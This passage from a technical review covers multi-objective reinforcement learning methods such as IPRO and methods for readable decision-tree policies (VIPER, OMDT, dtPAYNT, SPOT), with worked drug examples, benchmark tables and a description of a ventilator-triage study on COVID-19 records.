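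Because each search is confined to a region, weighted sums can find points off the convex hull. In the earlier drug example, no weighting selects the moderate drug at (4.9, 4.9) while the strong drug at (9, 1) and the mild one at (1, 9) are available. A region where both scores must be above 2 excludes those two drugs, so every weighting selects the moderate drug.

Delgrange and colleagues tested the method on 13 benchmarks from scheduling, planning and communication protocols, most of them in two sizes. Each run had a two-hour limit, and the tolerance was a percentage of each objective's range. The table shows some of the results.

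| Benchmark | Objectives | States | Time, 1% tolerance | Time, 0.1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduling, small | 3 | 17 | 3 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Job scheduling, large | 3 | 117 | 34 minutes | over 2 hours |
| Polling, small | 2 | 233 | 6 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Polling, large | 2 | 990 | 5 minutes | over 2 hours |
| Mutual exclusion, small | 3 | 1,795 | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |
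| Drone planning, small | 2 | about 200,000 | 7 minutes | 97 minutes |
| Drone planning, large | 2 | about 400,000 | 59 minutes | over 2 hours |

The method finished on 22 of the 25 models at the 1% tolerance but on only 12 at 0.1%. The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty, since a scheduling model with 117 states took about five times as long as a drone-planning model with about 200,000. All three models that failed at 1% had three objectives. The paper describes the method as successful on all 13 benchmarks, but the method did not finish on either mutual-exclusion model. It had found 65 points on the smaller one when time ran out.

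The fronts whose computation finished at 1% had between 3 and 76 points, few enough for a committee to look through. The model checker Storm confirmed by exact calculation that each policy achieved its reported values. Rounding errors could still have made the solver miss a slightly better policy.

None of the benchmarks is clinical. These results suggest that a treatment model with a few hundred states and two objectives is feasible if its transition probabilities are known. The output would still be a table with one row per state.

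### Scoring policies by a reference point

If the transition probabilities are unknown, a program can learn policies by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Most learning methods need a single score to maximise, but a weighted sum of the objectives over the whole problem would miss every policy off the hull. The Chebyshev function avoids this by measuring how far a policy is from a reference point.

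In the classic form of this method, the reference point is the best score on each objective separately, which is (9, 9) in the drug example. The strong drug matches the reference point on one objective and falls short by 8 on the other, so its largest shortfall is 8. The mild drug's largest shortfall is also 8. The first moderate drug falls short by 4.1 on both objectives, and the second, which scores (4.6, 4.6), falls short by 4.4 on both. Minimising the largest shortfall therefore selects the first moderate drug.

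Röpke and colleagues use a version that starts from a point $\mathbf{r}$ below the desired region, which they call the referent, and rewards progress from there:

$$s_{\mathbf{r}}(\mathbf{v}) = \min_j \lambda_j (v_j - r_j) + \rho \sum_j \lambda_j (v_j - r_j).$$

The factors $\lambda_j$ put the objectives on a common scale. With the referent $\mathbf{r} = (1,1)$, $\lambda_j = 1/8$ and $\rho = 0$, the strong and mild drugs score 0, the moderate drug about 0.49 and the second moderate drug 0.45. If the referent moves to (5, 0), the strong drug scores highest, because it is the only one with a value above 5 on the first objective. A program can find different parts of the front by moving the referent.

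The second term breaks ties. With a referent of (0, 0), the vectors (1, 2) and (1, 1) have the same minimum, although the first dominates the second. A small positive $\rho$ makes (1, 2) score higher, but it can also favor a policy that falls slightly below the referent on one objective and does very well on another. With a very large $\rho$, the function behaves like a weighted sum again, and in the drug example the extremes score highest once $\rho$ exceeds 19.5.

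A search that uses the Chebyshev function has to exclude stochastic policies separately, because a stochastic policy can score best. In White's example, the policy whose lower average is highest is a coin flip. A learner also can't apply the function to each reward and add up the results, for the same reason that it can't do this with the lower of two scores. Röpke and colleagues note that Van Moffaert and colleagues had already learned deterministic policies with a Chebyshev function, but without a guarantee of finding the whole front.

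### Searching the front one query at a time

Röpke and colleagues' method, Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), repeatedly looks for a policy that beats a chosen referent on every objective. They call the procedure that does this an oracle. If the oracle finds such a policy, or establishes that none exists, IPRO can rule out part of the remaining space. With the drugs from the earlier example, and no mixtures, it works as follows:

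1. **Bounding box.** Maximising each objective separately gives the strong drug at (9, 1) and the mild drug at (1, 9). Minimising each one gives a lowest score of 1. Every point on the front therefore lies in the square from (1, 1) to (9, 9).
2. **First query.** IPRO looks for a treatment that scores above 1 on both objectives, and the oracle returns the moderate drug at (4.9, 4.9).
3. **Pruning.** Anything that scores no higher than 4.9 on either objective is now irrelevant. Nothing can score above 4.9 on both, or the oracle would not have returned the moderate drug. Two rectangles remain, one from (4.9, 1) to (9, 4.9) and the other from (1, 4.9) to (4.9, 9).
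4. **Further queries.** IPRO looks for a treatment above (4.9, 1) and then for one above (1, 4.9). Neither exists, so it closes both rectangles and stops with a complete front of three drugs.

An analyst who stops early still knows how much could be missing. The best point that might exist in a remaining region is its upper corner. IPRO measures the distance from each upper corner to the nearest policy found so far, where distance means the largest gap on any single objective. The greatest of these distances is an upper bound on the error:

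$$\text{error} \le \max_{\mathbf{u}} \min_{\mathbf{v}} \|\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{v}\|_\infty.$$

In the example, the bound is 8 at the start and 3.9 after the first query. It can only fall as the search goes on. The bound is useful to a protocol committee because it shows how much better any overlooked compromise could be.

Röpke and colleagues also bound the number of queries. If objective $j$'s range contains $k_j$ steps of the chosen tolerance, IPRO needs at most

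$$\prod_j k_j - \prod_j (k_j - 1)$$

queries. With a tolerance of 1% of each range, that is 199 for two objectives, 29,701 for three and 3,940,399 for four. The formula counts only queries, and for deterministic policies with memory each query is itself an NP-hard problem.

IPRO's error bound depends on the oracle being right. For a known model, the oracle could be a mixed-integer program that maximises the sum of the objectives while requiring each to exceed the referent by the tolerance. Röpke and colleagues used neural networks in their experiments, and these may fail to find a policy that exists. IPRO corrects its records if it later finds a policy that beats a point it had closed. Otherwise, the mistake goes unnoticed and the error bound may be wrong.

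### Results on three test problems

Röpke and colleagues tried three standard learning algorithms as the oracle. Deep Q-networks (DQN) estimate the future rewards of each action, while advantage actor-critic (A2C) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) are policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The researchers compared IPRO with two methods that look for the convex hull, GPI-LS and Envelope Q-learning, and with Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN). PCN trains one network to aim for whichever trade-off the user requests, and is designed for problems in which chance does not affect the results of actions.

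The experiments used three simulated problems. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the fuel needed to reach it, and the front has concave regions that hull methods can't reach. In Minecart, a cart collects two kinds of ore while saving fuel, and some events are random. In MO-Reacher, the four objectives are to stay close to each of four balls arranged in a circle. The error is the largest distance from any point on the front to the nearest policy found, and the table shows its average over five runs.

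| Method | Deep Sea Treasure | Minecart | MO-Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| PCN | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

IPRO with A2C did well throughout and was clearly best on MO-Reacher. On Deep Sea Treasure, IPRO with PPO or DQN found the whole front in every run, as PCN did, but needed more trials than PCN because it learns one policy at a time. Both hull methods beat IPRO on Minecart, which was designed to have a convex front. IPRO with DQN had the largest error of any method on Minecart and did worse than both hull methods on MO-Reacher.

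The Minecart errors are hard to interpret because the objectives have different units. A gap of 0.42 would be large for ore, which goes up to 1.5, but negligible for fuel, which is bounded at 200. A second measure, computed with randomly generated utility functions, is how much utility a user could lose by choosing from a method's front instead of the best known front. By that measure, the A2C and PPO versions of IPRO were the best on Minecart, ahead of the hull methods.

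For this comparison, Röpke and colleagues pooled the results of all the methods and runs rather than computing the true front independently, so a policy that every method missed doesn't count as an error. They set the tolerance for Minecart and MO-Reacher to $10^{-15}$, which makes the bound on the number of queries far too large to be useful.

### What the learned policies look like

Röpke and colleagues motivate their focus on deterministic policies with medicine, where they say decisions must be interpretable and call deterministic treatment protocols "essential". IPRO's experiments provide no evidence on interpretability. No clinician read any of the policies, none of the problems was medical, and every policy was a neural network. The DQN for Minecart has four layers of 256 units, with almost 200,000 weights between those layers alone.

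The networks' inputs would also be unfamiliar to a clinician. Besides the current observation, they include the referent that IPRO is working on and the accrued reward, which is the set of running totals described in the previous section. Staff could hardly keep these totals by hand.

The A2C and PPO versions train a stochastic policy and, when they evaluate it, always take its most probable action. The evaluated policy can therefore have very different returns from the trained one. Suppose that in White's example a network ignores the accrued reward and gives A with probability 0.51 and B with probability 0.49. Its average return is about (15.3, 14.7), but always taking the more probable action means always giving A, which returns (30, 0).

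A network that uses the accrued reward can avoid this by favouring whichever objective is behind, but the method doesn't guarantee that it will. Röpke and colleagues say that training usually ends with a nearly deterministic policy anyway, and they cite a theoretical result that supports the practice under certain assumptions. They evaluated the deterministic versions, so the errors in the table include any loss from making the policies deterministic. A hospital that used such a method should likewise test the final policy and ignore the scores from training.

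DQN's actions are deterministic at evaluation, but its way of choosing them doesn't quite fit IPRO's goal of optimising average totals over all courses. The DQN version adds the reward accrued so far in one course to that course's expected future reward, then applies the Chebyshev function to the sum. If patients respond differently to the same drug, this tends to balance each patient's own totals rather than the averages. Many patients might prefer that, but IPRO's error bound doesn't measure it.

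Röpke's doctoral thesis, *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (2026), corrects the formula for this choice. The accrued reward is measured from the start of treatment, so future rewards must be discounted back to the start too. With a discount factor of 0.9, their weight after ten steps should be about 0.35, but the earlier paper's formula gives 0.9. The thesis reports the same errors as the paper and states that no other method can learn fronts with dents for deterministic policies with memory in general problems.

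IPRO could also search for readable policies. Its guarantees hold for any class of policies that has a reliable oracle, so an analyst could restrict the oracle to, say, decision trees with at most eight leaves. IPRO would then produce a front of readable protocols, with a bound on how much better any overlooked tree of that size could be. The oracle would need a method that can find the best such tree for a given referent.

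## How policies are written as decision trees

A policy for 1,000 states is a table with 1,000 rows. A decision tree can replace the table with a few questions, much like the flowcharts that clinicians already use. But patients who give the same answers get the same treatment, even if different treatments would suit them better. This also means that, with a small tree, a deterministic policy can do worse than a randomized one even when there is only one objective.

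### What makes a tree readable

A tree policy asks a series of questions, each of which usually compares one fact about the patient with a threshold. The answers lead to a leaf, which names an action. A simplified tree for schizophrenia, loosely based on the *INTEGRATE* flowchart, might be:

1. Have at least two drugs failed? If so, give clozapine.
2. If not, do symptoms persist after four weeks at a therapeutic dose? If so, change the drug.
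3. If not, has the patient gained at least 5% in weight? If so, add metformin. Otherwise, continue the present treatment.

This tree has three tests and four leaves. Its depth, the largest number of tests that any patient goes through, is three. A full tree of depth $k$ has $2^k - 1$ tests and $2^k$ leaves, so depth 3 allows up to seven tests and eight leaves. A clinician can use a tree of depth 10 quickly, because each patient goes through at most ten tests, but an auditor may have to check 1,024 leaves.

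Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, say that people should be able to work through a readable tree by hand in reasonable time and understand each part separately. They use trees of depth 3, but accept that the right limit is debatable. A binary tree of that depth has at most eight leaves, so it can't prescribe more than eight different actions, which may be too few if the protocol has to choose among many doses.

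Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, use the number of leaves as a rough measure of readability, but note that a larger tree may be easier to read than a smaller one if its variables are clearer. A nurse can find a patient's weight gain in the chart, whereas a test on a computer-generated group number would be hard to follow even in a tree with two leaves.

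### When patients share a leaf

In an ordinary MDP, an analyst can choose the best action for each state separately. The proof in the first section that a fixed rule is enough depends on this freedom. In a tree, one action has to serve every state in a leaf. If $\nu(s)$ is the share of the leaf's patients who are in state $s$, the average value of giving them action $a$ is

$$\sum_{s} \nu(s)\,Q(s,a),$$

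where $Q(s,a)$ now assumes that the patient follows the rest of the protocol afterwards. The best action therefore depends on which patients reach the leaf.

In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*, Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021) study protocols that have a separate tree for each decision period and a single expected cost to minimise. They show that, for given trees, the best choice of actions can depend on the starting population. Suppose a leaf contains two kinds of patients. Drug A costs 0 for the first kind and 10 for the second, and drug B costs the reverse. At a hospital where 70% of these patients are of the first kind, A costs 3 on average and B costs 7. At a hospital where only 30% are, B is better, even though each drug has the same effect on each kind of patient at both hospitals. A policy that could tell the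 two kinds apart would give A to the first and B to the second at either hospital.

The best choice can also depend on the patient's history. In another of their examples, half the patients start in one state and half in another, and everyone gets the same treatment at the first visit. By the second visit, 90% of the first group need one drug and 90% of the second need the other, while the rest do equally well on either. All the patients share a leaf, and a wrong drug costs 10. A clinician who remembers where each patient started can always give a suitable drug, at a cost of 0. Without that memory, either drug is wrong for 45% of patients, so the average cost is 4.5 whether the clinician gives everyone the same drug or flips a coin for each patient.

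If the protocol is allowed to use a patient's history, some deterministic choice of actions is always optimal. Given that history, the probability of each state in the leaf is fixed, so the averaging argument from the first section applies again.

Even a policy that ignores history doesn't need random choices if every visit has its own tree. A patient then passes through each leaf at most once, so an analyst can take the leaves one at a time and replace each random choice with its lowest-cost action, without raising the policy's expected cost. But separate trees make the protocol longer. With twelve visits and eight leaves per tree, an auditor would have to check 96 leaves.

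### How a coin flip can beat a fixed tree

If a clinic uses the same tree at every visit and ignores history, ruling out random choices can greatly reduce the reward. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example with two states and two actions, which can be read as two drugs. Only drug A works in one state, and only drug B works in the other. The right drug earns a reward of 1 and moves the patient to the other state, so the other drug is needed next. The wrong drug earns −1 and leaves the patient in the same state. Both states fall in the same leaf, so the tree treats them the same way.

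Suppose the clinic always gives A, and the patient needs A at the first visit. The first dose earns 1, and every later dose earns −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is

$$1 - (0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = 1 - 9 = -8.$$

Choosing the drug by a fair coin flip at each visit is right half the time, so it scores 0. Alternating between the drugs is right every time and scores 10.

| Rule | Patient needs A first | Patient needs B first |
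|---|---|---|
| Always give A | −8 | −10 |
| Flip a fair coin at every visit | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate, starting with A | 10 | 8 |
| Give the right drug for the actual state | 10 | 10 |

The table shows separately how much the score falls from using a small tree and how much it falls from ruling out chance. If the two kinds of patients are equally common, a policy that can tell the states apart scores 10. Putting both states in one leaf lowers the best score to 0, even if the clinic may choose at random. If it may not, the best score falls by another 9. This example has a single objective, for which requiring a deterministic policy doesn't lower the best score when every state has its own row.

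The coin flip has to happen at every visit. A mixture policy that draws one drug per patient and keeps to it scores −9 on average, which is no better than always giving A. As an earlier section explained, mixtures of fixed policies can match any average that a randomized policy can achieve when the policies are full tables. This example shows that this does not hold for trees.

Remembering the last drug solves the problem much better than choosing at random. If the chart shows which drug the patient had last, the tree only needs to test whether it was A. If so, the patient gets B, and otherwise A. This tree is deterministic, has two leaves and produces the alternating schedule. When a small tree does badly, it is therefore worth looking for missing information before considering a random choice.

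Choosing the actions for a tree's leaves is closely related to choosing actions under partial observability, where a policy sees only part of the state. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that finding the best memoryless policy in this setting is NP-hard, although such policies often perform fairly well. Choosing the tests is also hard. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that finding the best tree policy is NP-hard even when there is only one decision to make.

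### Copying a finished policy

A straightforward way to get a tree is to compute the best unrestricted policy and then fit a tree to it. The tool dtcontrol fits the policy exactly, with no limit on the tree's size. In one of Vos and Verwer's test problems, a robot crosses a three-dimensional grid in which it may disappear at any step. The tree from dtcontrol had 68 tests, but another tree with seven tests performed equally well.

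A tree that copies the best policy exactly may be large because the policy treats some states differently for very little benefit. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot in a slippery maze. The best policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps, only 4% more. A problem may also have several equally good policies, and some may be much easier to write as a tree than others. In the paper's experiments, some optimal policies fitted into trees of depth 2, although the optimal policy that the model checker Storm happened to return did not fit even into depth 5.

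If the tree has to be smaller than an exact copy, fitting it to the finished policy can produce a very poor protocol. Grand-Clément and colleagues point out that an action is optimal only if the right actions follow it. Suppose an operation is worth 10 with close follow-up and 2 without, and a drug is worth 6. The best policy is to operate and follow up closely. If the later trees are too small to describe the follow-up, the protocol should prescribe the drug, but a tree that copies the best policy's first decision will still recommend the operation.

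VIPER, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, copies more selectively. It begins with a strong policy, the teacher, and proceeds in rounds:

- It runs the current tree and records the states that it reaches.
- It looks up the teacher's action in each of these states.
- It gives each example a weight equal to the difference in value between the best and worst actions, so that states where a mistake could be costly count for more.
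- It fits a new tree to the weighted examples from all rounds so far.

These weights help when a tree is too small to copy all of the teacher's actions, but the teacher may still be a poor model for it. Vos and Verwer show this with Frozen Lake, a standard test problem in which an agent crosses slippery ice to reach a goal without falling into holes. On a 12-by-12 grid, the teacher often travelled through the right side. VIPER used some of its tree's eight leaves to copy the teacher's actions there, but an agent following the tree never reached that side, and too few leaves remained to avoid the holes on the left. The tree scored 0.19, on a scale where 0 is a policy that acts at random and 1 is the best unrestricted policy. A tree of the same depth that Vos and Verwer optimised directly scored 0.68.

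### Working backwards from the last visit

Grand-Clément and colleagues avoid part of this problem by fitting the last decision first. Their algorithm fits a tree for the final period, calculates the value of each state under that tree, and uses those values to fit a tree for the period before. It repeats this back to the first visit, so each tree takes account of the decisions that later trees will make. In the example of the operation, the algorithm would choose the drug because close follow-up was unavailable.

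The algorithm counts every state equally because the number of patients in each state depends on the trees for earlier decisions, which it has not yet chosen. Suppose a leaf contains a common state with 95% of the patients and a rare state with 5%. Drug A costs 4 in the common state and 0 in the rare one, and drug B costs 0 and 5. The unweighted totals are 4 for A and 5 for B, so the algorithm chooses A. But the average cost per patient is 3.80 for A and 0.25 for B. An analyst could estimate the share of patients in each state by simulating the finished protocol and then fit the trees again, but the new trees would change those shares too.

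The algorithm also does not use history, because history-dependent protocols would be impractical. There is no guarantee of how close its trees are to the best ones. The next section describes a test of the algorithm on ventilator triage.

Statisticians use a similar approach when they have patient records but no model of how patients respond. Tree-based reinforcement learning (T-RL) estimates how each patient would have done on the other treatments and builds trees from these estimates. It has to correct for doctors giving different treatments to different kinds of patients. *Censoring-Aware Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning for Estimating Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Censored Outcomes* (2025) extends T-RL to studies that end before some outcomes are known, for example when a patient is still alive at the last follow-up.

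These methods work best when the right rule is a tree. In the simulations in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, the tree method beat standard Q-learning when the benefits of treatment followed a tree structure. More data also made its results much less variable in that case, but helped less when the true pattern was not a tree.

### Optimising the tree directly

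Vos and Verwer's own method, OMDT, searches for the best tree of a given depth without a teacher. It builds on the linear program from the previous section, whose variables $y(s,a)$ count the discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. OMDT adds yes-or-no variables that select one threshold test for each branching point and one action for each leaf. Other constraints follow each state through the tests to its leaf and set $\pi(s,a)$ to 1 for that leaf's action and 0 for the rest. The condition

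$$y(s,a) \le \frac{\pi(s,a)}{1-\gamma}$$

then makes the count zero for every action the tree doesn't take. For the chosen action it has no effect, because the discounted visits can never add up to more than $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Vos and Verwer compared OMDT with VIPER on 13 problems, using trees of depth 3 and a two-hour limit. The table shows the results for seven of the problems, on the same scale as before.

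| Problem | States | VIPER | OMDT | Time for OMDT to prove its tree optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4 by 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 2 seconds |
| Inventory management | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 42 minutes |
| Frozen Lake, 12 by 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | over 2 hours |
| XOR, a pattern that is hard for trees | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 50 seconds |
| Traffic lights | 361 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 20 minutes |
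| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 | over 2 hours |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | over 2 hours |

OMDT did better than VIPER on eight of the 13 problems, tied on three and did worse on two. It was clearly worse only on tic-tac-toe, where its optimization program had more than 218,000 constraints. VIPER finished that problem in 21 seconds.

OMDT proved its tree optimal on seven problems. The best tree of depth 3 scored at least 0.95 on all of them, so a readable policy lost almost no performance, though these may be the easier problems. On the other six, the results don't separate the shortfall caused by the small tree from the shortfall caused by an unfinished search.

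Andriushchenko and colleagues' tool, dtPAYNT, instead starts with the set of all trees of a given depth and computes the best policy that uses, in each state, only actions that at least one of these trees would take there. No tree in the set can do better than this policy, so if the policy is no better than the best tree found so far, the tool discards the set. Otherwise, if one of the trees matches the policy, that tree becomes the new best. If none does, the tool splits the set in two and repeats the process on each part.

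dtPAYNT reportedly beat OMDT by orders of magnitude in a comparison covering 21 models and tree depths up to 8, with 20 minutes per run. On a model of how computers reach consensus, dtPAYNT found a tree with ten tests that achieved 93% of the best possible performance and was about 38 times smaller than dtcontrol's. It can also shrink an existing tree. For a model of network traffic with 1.5 million states, it reduced a tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1% of the performance.

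Some of dtPAYNT's trees may not be deterministic protocols. The tool allows an extra action that chooses at random among those available, and it uses this action whenever a leaf's action isn't available in the patient's state. According to the dtPAYNT paper, this can make trees smaller. A hospital that wants a fixed rule would have to replace any random choices and evaluate the tree again.

*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the search by dividing it into steps. It calculates the value of the current tree, then looks for a new tree that would be best for one decision if the current tree made all the later ones. Because the later values are fixed, the program doesn't have to track how patients move between states, and the search needs to branch only on the variables that describe the tree. For firewire, a network model with 4,093 states, the standard solver Gurobi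 took 11,528 seconds for one such step, while SPOT, running on ten processor cores, took 16.

Faster steps do not always lead to better trees. The next table shows scores for depth-3 trees after an hour. In the last column, SPOT started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes.

| Problem | States | OMDT | SPOT | SPOT with an OMDT start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer network repairs | 256 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
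| Tiger chasing an antelope | 625 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Shared network channel | 1,038 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.0029 |
| Firewire | 4,093 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.64 |
| Wireless network | 6,825 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On its own, SPOT beat OMDT on five of nine problems and did worse on four. Xiong and colleagues say that SPOT with an OMDT start "consistently outperforms" both other methods, but it did worse than OMDT on three problems in their own results. The improvement on firewire is large, but the 506% gain they report on the shared network channel is a rise from 0.0005 to 0.0029, which left the tree hardly better than random.

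SPOT is guaranteed to find the best tree only if some tree of the chosen size can match the best unrestricted policy. Otherwise, a tree that looks best for one decision may do badly when the clinic uses it at every visit. In the two-drug example, the basic procedure would switch between "always A" and "always B" forever.

The scores in the two tables are not comparable. After five minutes on tic-tac-toe, OMDT scored −0.06 in Vos and Verwer's tests and −1.02 in Xiong and colleagues' tests, so the two groups probably set up or scaled the problem differently.

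Xiong and colleagues also show a complete tree for the tiger, which covers 625 states with eight rules. For example, if the antelope is near the left wall and the tiger is far away, the tiger closes the horizontal gap. They describe the rules as sensible hunting strategies, but do not report asking anyone else to read them.

OMDT, dtPAYNT and SPOT all need a complete model with known probabilities. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead learns a tree by trial and error. It uses PPO, one of the algorithms from the previous section, but replaces the network that chooses actions with a tree. A neural network still estimates values during training. This doesn't make the final policy harder to read, because only the tree chooses actions.

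### Pruning a large tree

Another option is to start with a large tree and remove branches. Ringer and Tokic copied trained neural networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. Copying alone lowered scores a lot on the harder tasks. On a simulated walking robot, the average score fell from 3,917 to 1,815. But on one version of a spacecraft-landing task, the tree scored 233 and the network 149.

They then pruned the trees by three methods. The simplest cuts every branch at a chosen depth. Another stops splitting wherever almost all the examples at a branch have the same action. The third, which worked best in most tasks, counts how often the policy visits each part of the tree, removes the least-used parts and runs the smaller tree to measure its score. It keeps a change only if the drop in score stays within two limits, one for each step and one for the total. The record of accepted changes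 could help an auditor see how much each simplification lowered the score.

On a spacecraft-landing task with continuous controls, the full tree scored about 90% of its teacher's result. A tree with 126 leaves scored 62%, and one with 32 leaves scored 78%. The standard deviations were at least about half the average score, so the smaller tree's higher score may be due to chance. Even the 32-leaf tree has four times as many leaves as Vos and Verwer allow.

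Pruning branches by visit count could be dangerous in medicine. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a severe reaction, and the branch that deals with it prevents a loss of 50 points. Removing the branch lowers the average score by 0.05. If a typical score is 10, that is a loss of 0.5%, which might be within a reasonable tolerance. A clinical team would have to mark such branches as protected before pruning.

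### Trees for several objectives

With several objectives, a small tree limits which trade-offs a fixed rule can reach. In the first section's example, the strong drug scores (9, 1) and the mild drug scores (1, 9). Suppose all patients respond alike and the clinic cares about averages. A tree with no tests must give everyone the same drug, so it can only reach (9, 1) or (1, 9). One test that splits the patients in half makes (5, 5) possible. Splitting them into four equal groups adds (7, 3) and (3, 7). In general, a tree with $2^k$ equal leaves can reach $2^k + 1$ trade-offs. Choosing each patient's drug by a weighted coin flip can reach any point on the line between (9, 1) and (1, 9) without any tests.

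Ruling out random choices therefore reduces performance more when the tree is small. Extra tests reduce this loss, but in this example they have no medical purpose, like the earlier rule based on record numbers. If patients respond differently to treatment, a good test can improve both averages at once.

No published method seems to compute the Pareto front of small trees for an MOMDP, though several come close. *Policy learning for many outcomes of interest* (2022) produces a Pareto front of trees for a single decision. Fitting an optimal tree is too slow to repeat for a whole front, so the paper explores different weightings of the outcomes with trees that are faster to fit. Policymakers can then choose a weighting and compute the optimal tree for it. Because each tree maximises a weighted sum, the method can miss trade-offs in non-convex parts of the front. Statisticians have extended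 tree methods for multi-stage treatment to handle more than one outcome, but these methods combine the outcomes into one score according to given preferences. *APP-RL* also builds trees for one combined score, and lists optimising several objectives directly as future work.

*Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) searches for a Pareto front of small trees, but its trees explain the predictions of an existing model. The two objectives are the accuracy and simplicity of the explanation. A random search grows the trees step by step, and a logic solver then checks whether they are the best among similar trees. If the method measured treatment outcomes instead of accuracy, a protocol committee could use a similar front to see how much each extra test improves those outcomes.

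IPRO, from the previous section, could build a front of treatment trees if it had a method that finds the best tree above a given reference point $\mathbf{r}$. OMDT could do this with one extra constraint per objective, because its variables $y(s,a)$ already determine every total:

$$\sum_{s,a} y(s,a)\,R_j(s,a) \ge r_j + \tau \quad \text{for each objective } j,$$

where $R_j(s,a)$ is the expected reward on objective $j$ and $\tau$ is the tolerance. The program would then maximise the sum of the objectives.

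The main obstacle is time. At two hours per query and a 1% tolerance, the 199 queries that IPRO may need for two objectives would take about two and a half weeks, and the 29,701 it may need for three would take almost seven years. A query that ran out of time would also leave its region open, so the bound on what the front might be missing would stay high. Queries would probably run out of time often, since OMDT failed to finish on six of 13 problems with a single objective. A faster tree search such as dtPAYNT's might help, but someone would first have to adapt it to accept minimum scores on several objectives.

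A front of small trees might not be easy to read either. The largest front that Delgrange and colleagues completed at a 1% tolerance had 76 points. If each point were a tree with eight leaves, a committee would have to compare 608 leaves, and neighbouring trees might use completely different tests. An analyst could instead fix one set of tests that clinicians find sensible and vary only the actions at the leaves. The committee could then compare the options in a single table, with a row for each leaf and a column for each trade-off, but it would miss any better trade-off that required different tests.

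## What readable protocols cost in measured clinical problems

Several studies have estimated how much health patients lose when clinicians follow a readable protocol instead of the best possible policy. For ventilator triage and high blood pressure, the readable protocol did worse than the best possible policy but better than the official guideline. These studies mostly measure the loss from keeping a policy simple, and provide almost no evidence about the loss from ruling out randomized policies.

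### The price of interpretability

Garcia, Steimle and colleagues, in *Interpretable Policies and the Price of Interpretability in Hypertension Treatment Planning*, define the price of interpretability as the difference in value between the best unrestricted policy and the best readable one:

$$PI(\Pi_I) = J^{*} - \max_{\pi \in \Pi_I} J^{\pi}.$$

Here $\Pi_I$ is a class of readable policies, such as trees with at most eight leaves, $J^{\pi}$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ for a given starting population, and $J^{*}$ is the highest $J^{\pi}$ of any policy. If the best policy gives patients 20 healthy years on average and the best eight-leaf tree gives 19.9, requiring such a tree loses 0.1 healthy years per patient on average.

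An official guideline usually falls short by more than this, because the committee that wrote it did not search the whole class for the best rule. Its shortfall has two parts:

$$J^{*} - J^{\text{official}} = PI(\Pi_I) + \Big(\max_{\pi \in \Pi_I} J^{\pi} - J^{\text{official}}\Big).$$

A committee could recover the part in brackets by using a better rule that is just as easy to read. A simple rule can therefore beat an official one and still fall short of the optimum.

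Neither part measures the loss in performance from ruling out randomisation. The ventilator and hypertension models each have a single objective, so the unrestricted optimum can be deterministic, and drawing a readable protocol at random for each patient can't beat using the best one. To measure the loss, researchers would have to take a problem with several objectives or a limit on resources and solve it both with and without randomisation.

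### Ventilator triage

In 2015, New York State published a rule for rationing ventilators in a disaster. It uses the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 24, with higher scores for sicker patients. Until the ventilators run out, patients receive them in order of arrival. After that, clinicians assign each new patient a priority and reassess patients on ventilators after 48 and 120 hours.

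| Decision | Low priority | Medium priority | High priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment | 0, or above 11 | 8 to 11 | 1 to 7 |
| After 48 and 120 hours | above 11, or 8 to 11 and not improving | below 8 and not improving | below 8 and improving |

New patients with low priority do not get a ventilator. Patients already on one can lose it if someone with higher priority needs it, and those with low priority lose it first. The rule is deterministic and needs a little memory, because "improving" means the score has fallen since the last assessment.

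Grand-Clément and colleagues tested this rule on the records of 807 COVID-19 patients whom three hospitals in the Bronx put on ventilators between March and May 2020. The hospitals used up to 253 ventilators at once but never ran out, so the records include each patient's outcome on a ventilator. 543 of the 807 patients died despite being ventilated.

It is impossible to tell from the records how patients would have fared without a ventilator. For their main results, the researchers assumed that exclusion would kill a patient with probability 0.99 and otherwise make no difference to the outcome. Their clinical colleagues thought 0.90 or 0.95 more realistic, and the researchers report that lower values gave similar patterns.

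Their model follows one patient through the three decisions and uses costs to represent the shortage. A survival costs 1 and a death costs 100, and both costs rise by 10% for each further period on a ventilator. Excluding a patient multiplies the cost by 1.5 if the patient survives and divides it by 1.5 if the patient dies. A death after the full course of ventilation therefore costs 121, while a death after exclusion at the first assessment costs about 67. These costs favor excluding patients who would die even with a ventilator.

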